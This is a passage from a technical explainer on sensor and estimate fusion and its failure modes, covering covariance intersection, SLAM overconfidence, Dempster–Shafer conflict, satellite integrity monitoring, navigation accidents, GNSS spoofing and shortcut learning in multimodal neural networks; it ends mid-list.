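The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and designers usually choose the value that minimizes the size of P, measured for example by the sum of its variances. Without ω and 1 − ω, the formulas would be ordinary inverse-variance weighting. The rule in effect divides P₁ by ω and P₂ by 1 − ω, which enlarges both, and then fuses the estimates as if they were independent. At ω = ½, both covariances double. Neal Carlson's federated filter of 1988 had already enlarged covariances in this way for navigation systems whose local filters start from a common estimate.

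A short inequality shows why the enlargement is sufficient. For a single quantity, the fused error is a weighted sum of the two original errors, Ke₁ + Le₂. For any two numbers a and b,

$$(a+b)^2\le\frac{a^2}{\omega}+\frac{b^2}{1-\omega}$$

If a = Ke₁ and b = Le₂, and both sides are averaged over many cases, the left side becomes the real mean-square error of the fused estimate. The right side becomes K²P₁/ω + L²P₂/(1 − ω), which is the variance the rule reports. The inequality holds for every pair of errors, so the reported variance is at least as large as the real mean-square error, whether the errors are independent, identical or opposite. Forsling and colleagues give the corresponding proof for matrices.

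This makes the rule less precise. For a single quantity, the smallest P comes from giving all the weight to the estimate with the smaller variance, so the rule keeps that estimate and drops the other. Combining two estimates that each have a variance of 1 gives a variance of 1, even if they are independent and their average would have a variance of 0.5. If the two alternate in having the smaller variance, the output jumps between them.

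Covariance intersection does much better when the estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose one estimate has a standard deviation of 1 m east–west and 4 m north–south, and the other has the reverse. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of 1.37 m in both directions. If the errors were known to be independent, it would be 0.97 m.

Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, prove that no other unbiased linear rule can guarantee a smaller covariance when the correlation of two estimates is completely unknown. Their result extends an earlier proof to estimates that each cover only part of the state. The result does not apply to long chains of fusion. Forsling and colleagues note that using the rule repeatedly can make the covariance unnecessarily large, and that fusing three or more estimates does not preserve optimality.

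Designers can recover some precision if they know where the correlation comes from. Split covariance intersection divides each error into a part known to be independent and a part that may be correlated, and enlarges only the part that may be correlated. Combining two estimates that each have a variance of 1, half of it possibly correlated, then gives a variance of 0.75, which matches the correlated-average formula for r = 0.5, the worst case here. Inverse covariance intersection, from 2017, assumes that the estimates share information but no other source of error. In the two-direction example it gives 1.03 m, close to the independent figure. Both methods lose their guarantee if their assumption about the source of the correlation is wrong.

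Covariance intersection protects against unknown correlation, but its guarantee also fails if P₁ or P₂ is too small. In the earlier example, the biased sensor A understates its error and so has a smaller stated variance than the sound sensor B. Covariance intersection would therefore give all the weight to A's reading and discard B's correct one. The result would be wrong by eight stated standard deviations.

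### False certainty about heading

Covariance intersection suits systems that can't track their correlations. But a system that tracks all of them can still become overconfident. Researchers found this in simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), where a robot builds a map while locating itself in it. In the standard method of the late 1980s, an extended Kalman filter tracked the robot's position and heading, the positions of all landmarks, and every correlation among them.

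In *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (2001), Julier and Uhlmann tested the method on a stationary vehicle that repeatedly measured the distance and bearing of one beacon about 120 m away. Such measurements give only the beacon's position relative to the vehicle. Turning the vehicle and the whole map together would leave every reading unchanged, so the readings cannot reveal the vehicle's heading. Yet the filter's variance for the heading fell to less than 6% of its initial value, which reduced the standard deviation from 5° to little more than 1°.

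The false information comes from the straight-line approximations in the filter. If a beacon is 100 m away and the vehicle's heading is wrong by 1°, the filter places the beacon 1.75 m to the side, at right angles to the line of sight, and the covariance records the link between the two errors. By the next sighting, the beacon's estimated position has changed a little, and the estimated line of sight has turned by, say, 1°. The recorded sideways error is no longer exactly at right angles to the line of sight, and about 3 cm of the error now points along the line. The filter therefore treats the distance reading as if it depended on the heading by 3 cm per degree, although the distance does not depend on the heading. Each such reading has a small effect, but the effects add up over the hundreds of readings the filter processes.

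Increasing the assumed measurement noise, R, only slows the process. Julier and Uhlmann showed that if the filter changes its heading estimate for one value of R, it does so for every finite value.

In another test, the vehicle jumped by a known distance and the heading variance fell sharply. This is weaker evidence, because at least part of the drop was genuine. The filter knew the exact displacement in the map's coordinates, and seeing the beacon from both ends of a known displacement gives information about heading.

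The simulation of a moving vehicle is more troubling for anyone who tests such systems, because the failure appeared late. The vehicle drove in a circle among five beacons. For the first 3,000 steps the errors appeared to have settled within two of the system's stated standard deviations, but the map became inconsistent before step 5,000. Julier and Uhlmann suggested that the problem had escaped notice because most published experiments covered only a few hundred steps. The few long ones used a compass, which measures heading directly and removes much of the error.

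In 2008, Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis, in *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM*, traced the fault to the number of directions in which the filter believes it can learn. With one landmark on a flat surface, the state has five numbers: two for the robot's position, one for its heading and two for the landmark. The measurements cannot reveal three kinds of change, namely shifting everything east, shifting everything north, and rotating everything. They therefore constrain only two combinations of the five numbers. In the filter's linear model, each sighting contributes two equations with these coefficients:

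$$\begin{bmatrix}-I & -J\,d & I\end{bmatrix}$$

The three blocks correspond to the robot's position, its heading and the landmark's position. I is the identity matrix, J is a quarter turn, and d is the vector from the robot's starting position to the landmark. If d is the same at every sighting, every sighting repeats the same two equations. The standard filter recomputes d from its latest estimates, so d changes slightly each time and the equations change with it. Together, the old and new equations appear to determine a third combination, the rotation. The measurement noise does not appear in these coefficients, so increasing it cannot help.

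The fix is to compute the coefficients from the first available estimate of each landmark and each robot position, and never revise them. The filter still updates its estimates. Huang and colleagues compared the modified filter with the standard filter and with an ideal filter that uses the true positions in its coefficients, which is possible only in simulation. The NEES for the robot's position and heading should be 3. Over 100 runs of each scenario, the results were as follows:

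| Filter | NEES, ten loops of a circle | NEES, exploring new ground | Position error on the loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.79 | 8.05 | 0.98 m |
| First estimates | 3.68 | 4.07 | 0.70 m |
| Ideal | 3.05 | 4.16 | 0.69 m |

Each approximation is worse because the first estimates are less accurate than the latest ones, but the approximations are consistent with one another, which matters more. The repair does not make the filter fully consistent. Even the ideal filter has a NEES of 4.16 on new ground, so other approximation errors remain. Huang and colleagues also chose higher sensor noise than is usual in practice to make the effect easier to see, so the gain on a real robot may be smaller.

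### Two doctors who disagree

The rules described so far combine estimates without checking whether they are compatible. In both the Kalman filter and covariance intersection, the covariance of the combined estimate does not depend on how far apart the two original estimates are. The best-known example of what can happen when sources directly contradict each other comes from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

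In this theory a source distributes a total belief of 1 over sets of possible answers. It can assign belief to a single answer, to a group of answers, or to the set of all answers, which amounts to "don't know". Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each belief of one with each belief of the other and giving the product to the answers that both sets contain. Some pairs of sets have no answer in common, and the total of their products is the conflict, K. The rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − K:

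$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\varnothing}m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

Lotfi Zadeh criticised the rule in a 1979 memorandum and again in an article for a wider audience, *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. The products are as follows.

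| | Concussion, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis, 0.99** | 0.9801 (conflict) | 0.0099 (conflict) |
| **Tumour, 0.01** | 0.0099 (conflict) | 0.0001 (tumour) |

The conflict, K, adds up to 0.9999, which leaves 0.0001, all of it for the tumour. Dividing that by 1 − K gives exactly 1, so the rule assigns complete certainty to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely. Zadeh objected to the division, which removes all trace of the conflict from the result.

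Defenders of the rule reply that it assumes both sources are fully reliable, and that its answer is correct under that assumption. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of zero, and the second gave meningitis zero. If both exclusions are right, a tumour is the only possibility left, however unlikely it seemed. Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result, so switching to another theory would not remove the difficulty.

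The defence is logically sound, but it depends on two zeros that the doctors may not have meant literally. The result is a poor basis for treatment because a tiny change to those zeros alters it so much. If each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of 0.1% and lowered their own from 99% to 98.9%, the combined probability of a tumour would drop from 100% to 4.8%, and the other two diagnoses would get 47.6% each.

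Shafer's own theory includes a repair called discounting. If a source is reliable with probability α, one multiplies all its beliefs by α and assigns the remaining 1 − α to "don't know". Applied to both doctors, this gives:

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 49.0% | 49.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% |

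Doubting each doctor by 1% is enough to restore a sensible answer. But someone has to supply the reliabilities, and the result can depend heavily on them. If the first doctor stays at 100% and the second is set to 90%, the rule returns meningitis at 98.9%. Others changed the rule itself. Ronald Yager's version moves the conflict to "don't know", which here would leave 99.99% undecided. This is safe, but a system with one faulty sensor could then conclude little even when its other sensors were sound.

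Discounting does not correct double counting, because Dempster's rule also assumes independent sources. If two doctors each give the same answer 90% confidence, and each opinion is discounted to 90% reliability, the rule gives that answer 95.8%. That would still be too high if one doctor had copied the other. Some neural networks now combine their single-channel branches with this rule and inherit both assumptions.

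### Estimating the correlation

Recent work tries to recover the precision that covariance intersection gives up. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, consider linear fusion mature when nothing is known about the correlation, but still an active subject when the correlation is partly known. Forsling and colleagues describe methods that use an upper limit on the correlation, and they cite work from 2021 that learns such limits from data. For two estimates with a variance of 1, a limit of r guarantees a variance of (1 + r)/2, so a reliable limit of 0.2 would lower it to 0.6. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails when several robots or sensors observe the same world, so fusion in these settings needs some knowledge of the correlation.

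To measure the correlation between two channels' errors, an engineer needs to know the true value for a good number of cases. With 100 pairs of errors and a real correlation of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.075. Without the true values, the engineer can only use the differences between channels, which can mislead. Suppose two channels each have a stated error variance of 1 but a real variance of 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between the channels has a variance of 2, the same as for two independent channels with a variance of 1. The system would therefore report a fused variance of 0.5 when the real one is 1.5.

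A measured correlation also applies only to the conditions it was measured in. If ten channels have a correlation of 0.1 in clear weather, the variance of their average is 0.19s². If fog affects all of them and raises the correlation to 0.8, the variance becomes 0.82s², more than four times as large, even if no single channel has become noisier. A system that learned its correlations in clear weather would still report 0.19s² in fog.

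## Redundant sensors, slow drift and wrong exclusions (from the 1980s)

Comparing two channels can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. With three channels, the faulty one can be identified because it disagrees with the other two, provided that only one has failed. Satellite navigation has developed this idea into a formal method, known in aviation since the late 1980s, according to the *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report*. The method handles a sudden fault in one channel well, but a slow drift is much harder to catch. A system that excludes channels can also exclude the wrong one.

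### Comparing three sensors

*Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) compares two widely used tests for such faults on the simplest case, three measurements of one quantity. Suppose three sensors measure a distance of 10.0 m, each with independent noise of 1 m. Two read 10.0 m, and the faulty third sensor reads 17.5 m. Their average is 12.5 m, with a stated standard deviation of 0.58 m.

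Solution separation leaves out each sensor in turn and measures how far the average moves. The variance of that movement is the variance of the average without the sensor minus the variance of the full average. Here the difference is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 m², so the standard deviation is 0.41 m.

| Sensor left out | Average of the other two | Movement | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.75 m | 1.25 m | 3.1 |
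| Second | 13.75 m | 1.25 m | 3.1 |
| Third | 10.0 m | 2.5 m | 6.1 |

Leaving out the faulty sensor moves the average furthest, and the other two sensors agree with each other, so the system can exclude the faulty one. The other test adds up the squared differences between the readings and their average, divided by the noise variance. The total here is 37.5. Without a fault, it would average 2 and exceed 13.8 only once in a thousand cases. This test resembles the NIS, but it compares the sensors with one another instead of with a prediction.

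Both tests go wrong if two sensors share a fault. If the second and third both read 17.5 m, the first differs from them by 6.1 standard deviations, and the system excludes the only correct reading. The remaining two agree perfectly, and the result is wrong by 7.5 m with a stated standard deviation of 0.71 m.

### Five satellites to detect a fault, six to exclude it

A satellite receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. Its clock is not accurate enough for this, so it has to solve for the clock's offset as well as its three coordinates. That makes four unknowns, as Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* explains, and four satellites are enough to find them. But four equations in four unknowns normally have an exact solution even if one distance is wrong by a kilometre, so the measurements show no inconsistency that would reveal the error.

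With a fifth satellite, the receiver can detect a fault, because five distances will generally not fit a single position if one of them is wrong. It still can't tell which one, since any four of the five fit exactly. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and test the other five. Their distances will fit a single position if the omitted satellite is the faulty one, and otherwise they usually won't. This method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), "autonomous" because the receiver needs no help from the ground.

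Receivers that use several countries' satellites have many more signals to compare. Joerger and Pervan put the number of satellites in view at 25 to 35 for four systems together, compared with five to ten for one. The extra satellites make the test more sensitive, but they also make it more likely that at least one is faulty at any given time. If every alarm forced a pilot to abandon an approach, interruptions would be too frequent, so designers let the receiver exclude the suspect satellite and carry on.

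Joerger and Pervan show that exclusion reduces interruptions at the cost of a higher integrity risk. For detection alone, this is the probability that the position error ε exceeds an alert limit ℓ while the test statistic q stays below its threshold T:

$$P\bigl(|\varepsilon|>\ell,\ |q|<T\bigr)$$

Exclusion adds the risk that the receiver raises an alarm, drops a healthy satellite and keeps using the faulty one. After an alarm, more than one set of satellites may pass the test, and the procedure allows the receiver to use any of them. Engineers calculate the total risk by adding up the risk from each listed fault, weighted by that fault's probability. The size of a fault is not known in advance, so they assume the most harmful size.

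Even a perfect test for faults would not show how far ordinary noise has shifted the position estimate. If the noise is normally distributed, the position error it causes is statistically independent of the test statistic. For example, three working sensors that all happen to read 1 m too high agree as well as three that are exactly right.

### Protection levels

A standard deviation describes the errors to expect when everything works, while a protection level is an error bound that also accounts for undetected faults. Lee and O'Laughlin define the horizontal protection level in *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System* as a position error that, if exceeded, the system will detect with a probability of 0.999.

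Solution separation gives such a bound directly. The error of the full solution equals its distance from a smaller solution plus the error of that smaller solution. If the smaller solution leaves out the faulty satellite, it contains only ordinary noise, and its error stays below 3.09 of its standard deviations with a probability of 0.999. Call this limit A. If there has been no alarm, the distance between the two solutions is below the detection threshold D. The total error is therefore at most D + A. The receiver does not know which satellite might be faulty, so it computes the sum for every smaller solution and takes the largest:

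$$\mathrm{HPL}=\max_n\,(D_n+A_n)$$

For the three sensors, a threshold of 5.1 standard deviations gives about one false alarm in three million tests. D is then 2.08 m and A is 2.18 m, so the protection level is 4.3 m, more than seven times the stated deviation of 0.58 m. The extra width covers a fault just too small to set off the alarm.

The receiver compares the protection level with a limit for the current phase of flight, which is 555 m for the approaches that Lee and O'Laughlin studied. If the level is higher, integrity monitoring is unavailable for that approach, even if the position looks good. This turns a possible silent failure into a declared loss of service. The guarantee still assumes, among other things, that the noise is as stated and that at least one of the smaller solutions is free of faults. If two of the three sensors share a bias and the design allows for only one fault,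 every pair includes a faulty sensor and the bound no longer holds.

The original RAIM supports only lateral guidance. An advanced version, ARAIM, is meant to support vertical guidance too, where an undetected error is more dangerous. By 2023, six groups had implemented its reference algorithm, according to *Implementation of the Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (2023).

### Why a slow error escapes

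When satellites are scarce, an inertial system can serve as the spare channel. It adds up accelerations and rotations to work out how far it has travelled. It has almost no short-term noise, but its error grows with time, whereas satellite positions are noisy but do not normally drift. A sudden jump in a satellite's signal is therefore easy to detect, but a slow error is harder to detect because the Kalman filter that combines the two systems' data treats it as a natural change in position or velocity and adjusts to it.

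The earlier filter for a drifting quantity had process noise Q of 0.01 m² and a stated deviation of 0.31 m. If the same filter tracks a constant distance while a fault makes the sensor's readings drift by 0.01 m at every step, the process noise that lets it follow real changes also makes it follow the fault. The estimate again stays about 0.1 m behind the readings, so the average innovation is only a tenth of its standard deviation. After 1,000 steps the estimate is wrong by 9.9 m, or 32 stated deviations, but the innovations look no different from those at step 50.

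Averaging the innovations over a longer window makes the drift easier to detect. If a window began just as the fault did, the average would be three standard errors from zero after about 920 steps, when the estimate would be wrong by 9.1 m. A better model of the motion would reduce both the delay and the error. If it allowed the designer to safely lower Q to 0.0001 m², the gain would be 0.01 and the estimate would follow the drift less closely. The average would then reach three standard errors after about 85 steps, with an error of only 0.28 m. A more accurate inertial unit has the same effect in an aircraft.

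Lee and O'Laughlin simulated an airliner with too few satellites for ordinary RAIM. One satellite's signal developed a steadily growing error, and two monitoring methods looked for it. One was solution separation. The other, called extrapolation, averages innovations over 2.5, 10 and 30 minutes. In the main tests, both took about the same time:

| Growth of the error | Time to detection | Error in the distance by then |
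|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | about 25 minutes | 150 m |
| 0.5 m/s | about 10 minutes | 300 m |
| 2 m/s | about 5 minutes | 600 m |

For the slowest error, the two longer averages crossed the threshold, but the 2.5-minute average did not. These runs contained no random noise, so the times would vary in practice.

The methods differed more in their protection levels. Solution separation gave a guaranteed bound, but it was often too wide to use. After the method had excluded the satellite with the slowest error, its protection level rose to 1,700 m and stayed above the 555 m limit for almost 45 minutes. The extrapolation method's level peaked at little more than 400 m, which was within the limit, but nobody could prove that this was a true bound. The method's manufacturer relied on extensive simulation, and Lee and O'Laughlin had too few runs to confirm its results.

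The best window length depends on the fault. Quartararo and Langel (2022), in *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*, compared three monitors on a simulated aircraft whose satellite-measured height drifted from the true height at an increasing rate. The first monitor tested each moment separately, and the second added up all the normalised innovations since the start. The third combined the test of each moment with 60 windows run side by side, ranging from ten seconds to ten minutes. The table gives each monitor's highest detection rate in 100 runs with an aviation-grade inertial unit.

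| Drift after 10 minutes | Each moment separately | Everything since the start | Bank of windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| 500 m | 2% | 8% | 100% |
| 750 m | 19% | 48% | 100% |
| 1,000 m | 84% | 100% | 100% |

The bank of windows reached a 99% detection rate for the 750 m drift after about a minute, when the height was wrong by only 8 m. But it missed the 250 m drift in most runs. With a cheaper, tactical-grade unit, it detected a 1,000 m drift in only one run out of 100.

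A monitor that never stops accumulating collects so much ordinary noise before a fault begins that a small fault no longer stands out. It also becomes very sensitive to errors in the assumed noise. In an example by Quartararo and Langel, setting the assumed variance 4% too low eventually produced a hundred times the intended rate of false alarms, while setting it 4% too high reduced false alarms to a thousandth of the intended rate. Setting the variance too high also makes the monitor less likely to catch a real fault.

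Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help either. For some drifts, the calculated chance of detection with the cheaper unit peaked about 100 seconds after the fault began and then fell. The filter kept accepting the false readings, so its estimate moved towards them and the innovations shrank. *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems*, a paper from Imperial College London, reports that testing for the rate of drift cut the detection time for the worst slow error by 40%.

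### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed. It chirped quietly for a second, showed the letters "DR" on a small display and marked its data as invalid. The autopilot did not recognise that mark because its designers had expected any position labelled as GPS to come from satellites. The receiver could have triggered an external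 alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The autopilot checked the receiver's position against its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 m. But once the cable was loose, the receiver's position also came from dead reckoning, with the same gyrocompass and speed log. The two positions therefore remained almost identical while wind and current pushed the ship west at an average of about half a knot. The check would probably have missed a slow drift in genuine satellite data too, because whenever the positions agreed, the autopilot continued its own calculation from the receiver's position.

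The ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, which gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and did not compare the two. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they used figures from the satellite receiver, so the chart agreed with the screen. The chief officer testified that he had compared the receivers twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

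Other evidence was available. The depth alarm might have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy he expected because it appeared at about the right time and place. The second officer didn't see the next buoy but told the master that he had. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first among the causes, which also included their training and the design of the bridge system. The crew had sailed with the equipment for three years, and earlier losses of satellite data had usually set off the loud alarm, so its silence would have seemed to confirm the position.

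### Two landers and their altimeters

The bridge system of the *Royal Majesty* never detected a disagreement between its inputs. In two later accidents, the software detected one but treated the wrong source as faulty.

The European Space Agency's lander Schiaparelli reached Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the findings of the inquiry. When the parachute opened, the capsule swung faster than its inertial unit could measure, and the unit raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the capsule's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was actually swinging to and fro. The estimated orientation was therefore wrong by about 165°, which is nearly upside down. At 150° a second, a rate that simulations before the flight had shown to be possible, an error of that size builds up in 1.1 seconds.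 The engineers had expected the flag to last only 15 milliseconds, in which case the landing would probably have succeeded.

The radar altimeter then began to supply correct distances to the ground. To get the altitude, the software multiplied each distance by the cosine of the capsule's angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km would become an altitude of −3.6 km. A consistency check found that the radar and the inertial data disagreed. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar error. But because the capsule could not land without the radar, the software used the radar data anyway after five seconds and combined them with the wrong orientation.

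The negative altitude met the conditions for the last stages of landing, so the software released the parachute and ran the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30 (ESA, *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*). The capsule fell from 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s. The software didn't check whether the altitude was plausible. The inquiry recommended simple checks, for example that an altitude can't be negative and can't drop from 3.7 km to below zero in a second. The radar echoes were evidence against the estimate that the capsule was upside down, because its radar would then have pointed at the sky. Tolker-Nielsen reports the board's view that the capsule could still have landed by using the radar to recover its orientation.

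HAKUTO-R, a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace, failed in the opposite way on 26 April 2023. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The altimeter correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude, but its reading now differed from the lander's own estimate by more than the software allowed. The software classed the altimeter as faulty and ignored it from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned, but was still about 5 km up when its estimated altitude reached zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

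The company had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. It had also changed the landing site after the critical design review in 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

In both accidents the altimeter was right and the lander's own estimate was wrong. Schiaparelli's software accepted a bad inertial reading, while HAKUTO-R's rejected a good altitude reading. Adjusting the gate can't prevent both errors, because a gate only compares a reading with a prediction. If the difference between them averages about five standard deviations, a gate set at three rejects 98% of readings and a gate set at six accepts 84%, whether the reading or the prediction is wrong.

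Accepting a bad reading or rejecting a good one can leave the stated uncertainty small. A bad reading lowers a Kalman filter's variance as much as a good one, and after a rejection the variance grows only by the process noise, which the designer chose for ordinary motion and not for a 3 km cliff. A long run of rejections is a reason to doubt the estimate, and so is an impossible value. To find out which of two sources is wrong, the system needs a third, such as a terrain map, or a test of whether each is plausible by itself.

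### False satellite signals

The faults described so far were accidental, but spoofing causes faults deliberately. It involves broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver calculate a wrong position or time. Jamming drowns out the real signals, and crews usually notice it at once because systems stop working. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, considers spoofing the greater safety risk because crews may take longer to detect it.

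RAIM offers limited protection against spoofing because it checks for one satellite that disagrees with the rest. A spoofer can make all the signals agree on the same wrong position, which is the most extreme form of shared error. An inertial unit can provide an independent check because it does not use radio signals, but a gradual false drift raises the same difficulty as a slow fault. *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* tests an inertial monitor against a worst case, in which the attacker can follow the aircraft's movements and chooses the most dangerous errors. The simulated drift in Quartararo and Langel's study also affected all the satellite signals together, and their results suggest that protection depends heavily on the quality of the inertial unit and on how much past data the monitor can use.

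Most spoofing that affects airliners is a side effect of military activity, mainly attempts to mislead drones and missiles. BBC's *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS*, from May 2026, gives counts by the company SkAI Data Services. In the Baltic region, cases rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025. In the Persian Gulf, 99 flights reported spoofing in February 2026 and 5,381 in March, after the war with Iran began. According to Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, satellite interference of all kinds affects around 900 flights a day.

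A false position can spread through an aircraft because many systems use it. Many airliners have a hybrid mode that corrects the inertial position with satellite data. This works well in normal conditions, but false satellite signals can also corrupt the inertial position that should expose them. In 2024 EASA listed a possible deviation of the hybrid position as a symptom of spoofing. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, warns in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) that false satellite data can override more robust sensors. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an industry group, lists as a separate concern that a corrupted receiver may appear normal.

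Some of the effects are noticeable. Ground-proximity systems have issued pull-up warnings to crews flying at a safe height. Hunt quotes the federation's president, Ron Hay, who fears that pilots will get used to such warnings and stop trusting them. Pilots could then easily dismiss a real warning.

The main defence is to keep at least one position free of satellite data. In the design that Lee and O'Laughlin analysed, the processor calculates corrections to the inertial position but never feeds them back into the inertial unit, so an uncorrected inertial position remains available. Crews can also switch off the satellite inputs. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) recommends this for the flight management computer and, where fitted, the hybrid mode, but warns that the terrain warning system and the weather radar remain exposed. It also suggests using ground beacons as an independent check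 and watching the receiver's date. A changed date is a strong sign that the receiver will have trouble recovering.

*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's three-phase strategy and how it records interference on board. In *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (November 2026), the US government's audit office, the GAO, found that the Federal Aviation Administration still has more to do.

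A position calculated from inertial sensors alone is immune to spoofing but typically drifts by one or two miles an hour, according to the manufacturer Honeywell. Lee and O'Laughlin calculated how long an airliner's estimated position would stay within 0.3 nautical miles of its true position, with 95% probability, after the loss of all satellite signals. With a navigation-grade gyroscope, it would stay within that limit for 20 to 30 minutes, depending on how much the aircraft turned. With a gyroscope a hundred times less accurate, it would do so for four and a half minutes in straight flight and less than one minute after a half-turn.

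## Neural networks that rely on one input (from 2016)

An engineer can look up how much each sensor counts in a navigation filter, because the weights are calculated from variances that somebody wrote down. In a neural network, training adjusts millions of numbers until the network's answers match the correct ones on a set of examples. The influence of each input channel is a by-product that nobody sets or can read off the finished network. A network can therefore take in two channels and base nearly all its answers on one.

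### Answers guessed from the question

A well-documented early case is visual question answering, in which a system receives a picture and a question about it and gives a short answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced the task in *VQA*, with a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that a question's wording often gave the answer away. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" scored 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a". People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they asked about a clock tower only when the picture showed one.

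Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested how much three systems used the image. They used 263 questions, each paired with at least 25 different images. The simplest system gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of these questions, compared with 42% and 40% for two systems that could focus on parts of an image. The researchers noted that this behaviour is in a sense correct, since training rewards a system for reproducing the statistics of its dataset.

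Goyal and colleagues built a second version of the dataset to remove the shortcut. For each question, workers looked at 24 images similar to the original and tried to pick one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. They found none for 22% of the questions. When they did find one, a system that receives only the question must give a wrong answer for at least one of the two images, because it can't tell them apart. The table gives accuracies for systems trained on the original data.

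| System | Original test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% |
| Sees only the question | 48.2% | 41.4% |
| Winner of the 2016 challenge | 60.4% | 54.2% |

The winner lost about six points, and the system without pictures lost about seven. The gap between them stayed at 12 to 13 points, so the picture contributed about as much as before, and the lost points were ones a system could get from the wording alone. Training on balanced data helped only partly. Another system gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs before retraining and in 49.4% after. Some current models even answer questions about images that nobody supplied.

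### Worse with more inputs

The problem also appears in tasks without biased questions. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise human actions in video clips. A network that used only the colour frames was right 72.6% of the time. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow, a record of how each point in the picture moves, lowered it to 70.0%. In principle, extra inputs should not reduce accuracy, since the larger network could match the smaller one with the weights of the extra channels set to zero.

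Other researchers measured what each channel contributes inside a jointly trained network. In *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on the output of each channel's encoder, the part that turns raw input into features. In *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) instead isolated each channel's share of the joint output. The first four rows come from Du and colleagues and the last two from Li and colleagues.

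| Task | Channel | Trained alone | Inside the joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (UCF101) | Colour video | 77.1% | 75.7% |
| Actions (UCF101) | Optical flow | 75.0% | 48.1% |
| Sounds (VGG-Sound) | Audio | 45.2% | 43.4% |
| Sounds (VGG-Sound) | Colour video | 23.2% | 15.6% |
| Emotions (CREMA-D) | Audio | 62.6% | 57.1% |
| Emotions (CREMA-D) | Video | 75.9% | 22.7% |

In each task, joint training left one channel nearly as good as when trained alone and the other much worse. On CREMA-D, the network underused video, the better channel. A network trained on video alone scored 75.9%, but the joint network scored only 61.1%, and its video channel did little better than guessing among six emotions.

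### How one channel stops another from learning

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, traced the effect to how training distributes its corrections in a network with late fusion of audio and video features.

1. Each channel produces a score for every possible answer, and the network adds the two channels' scores.
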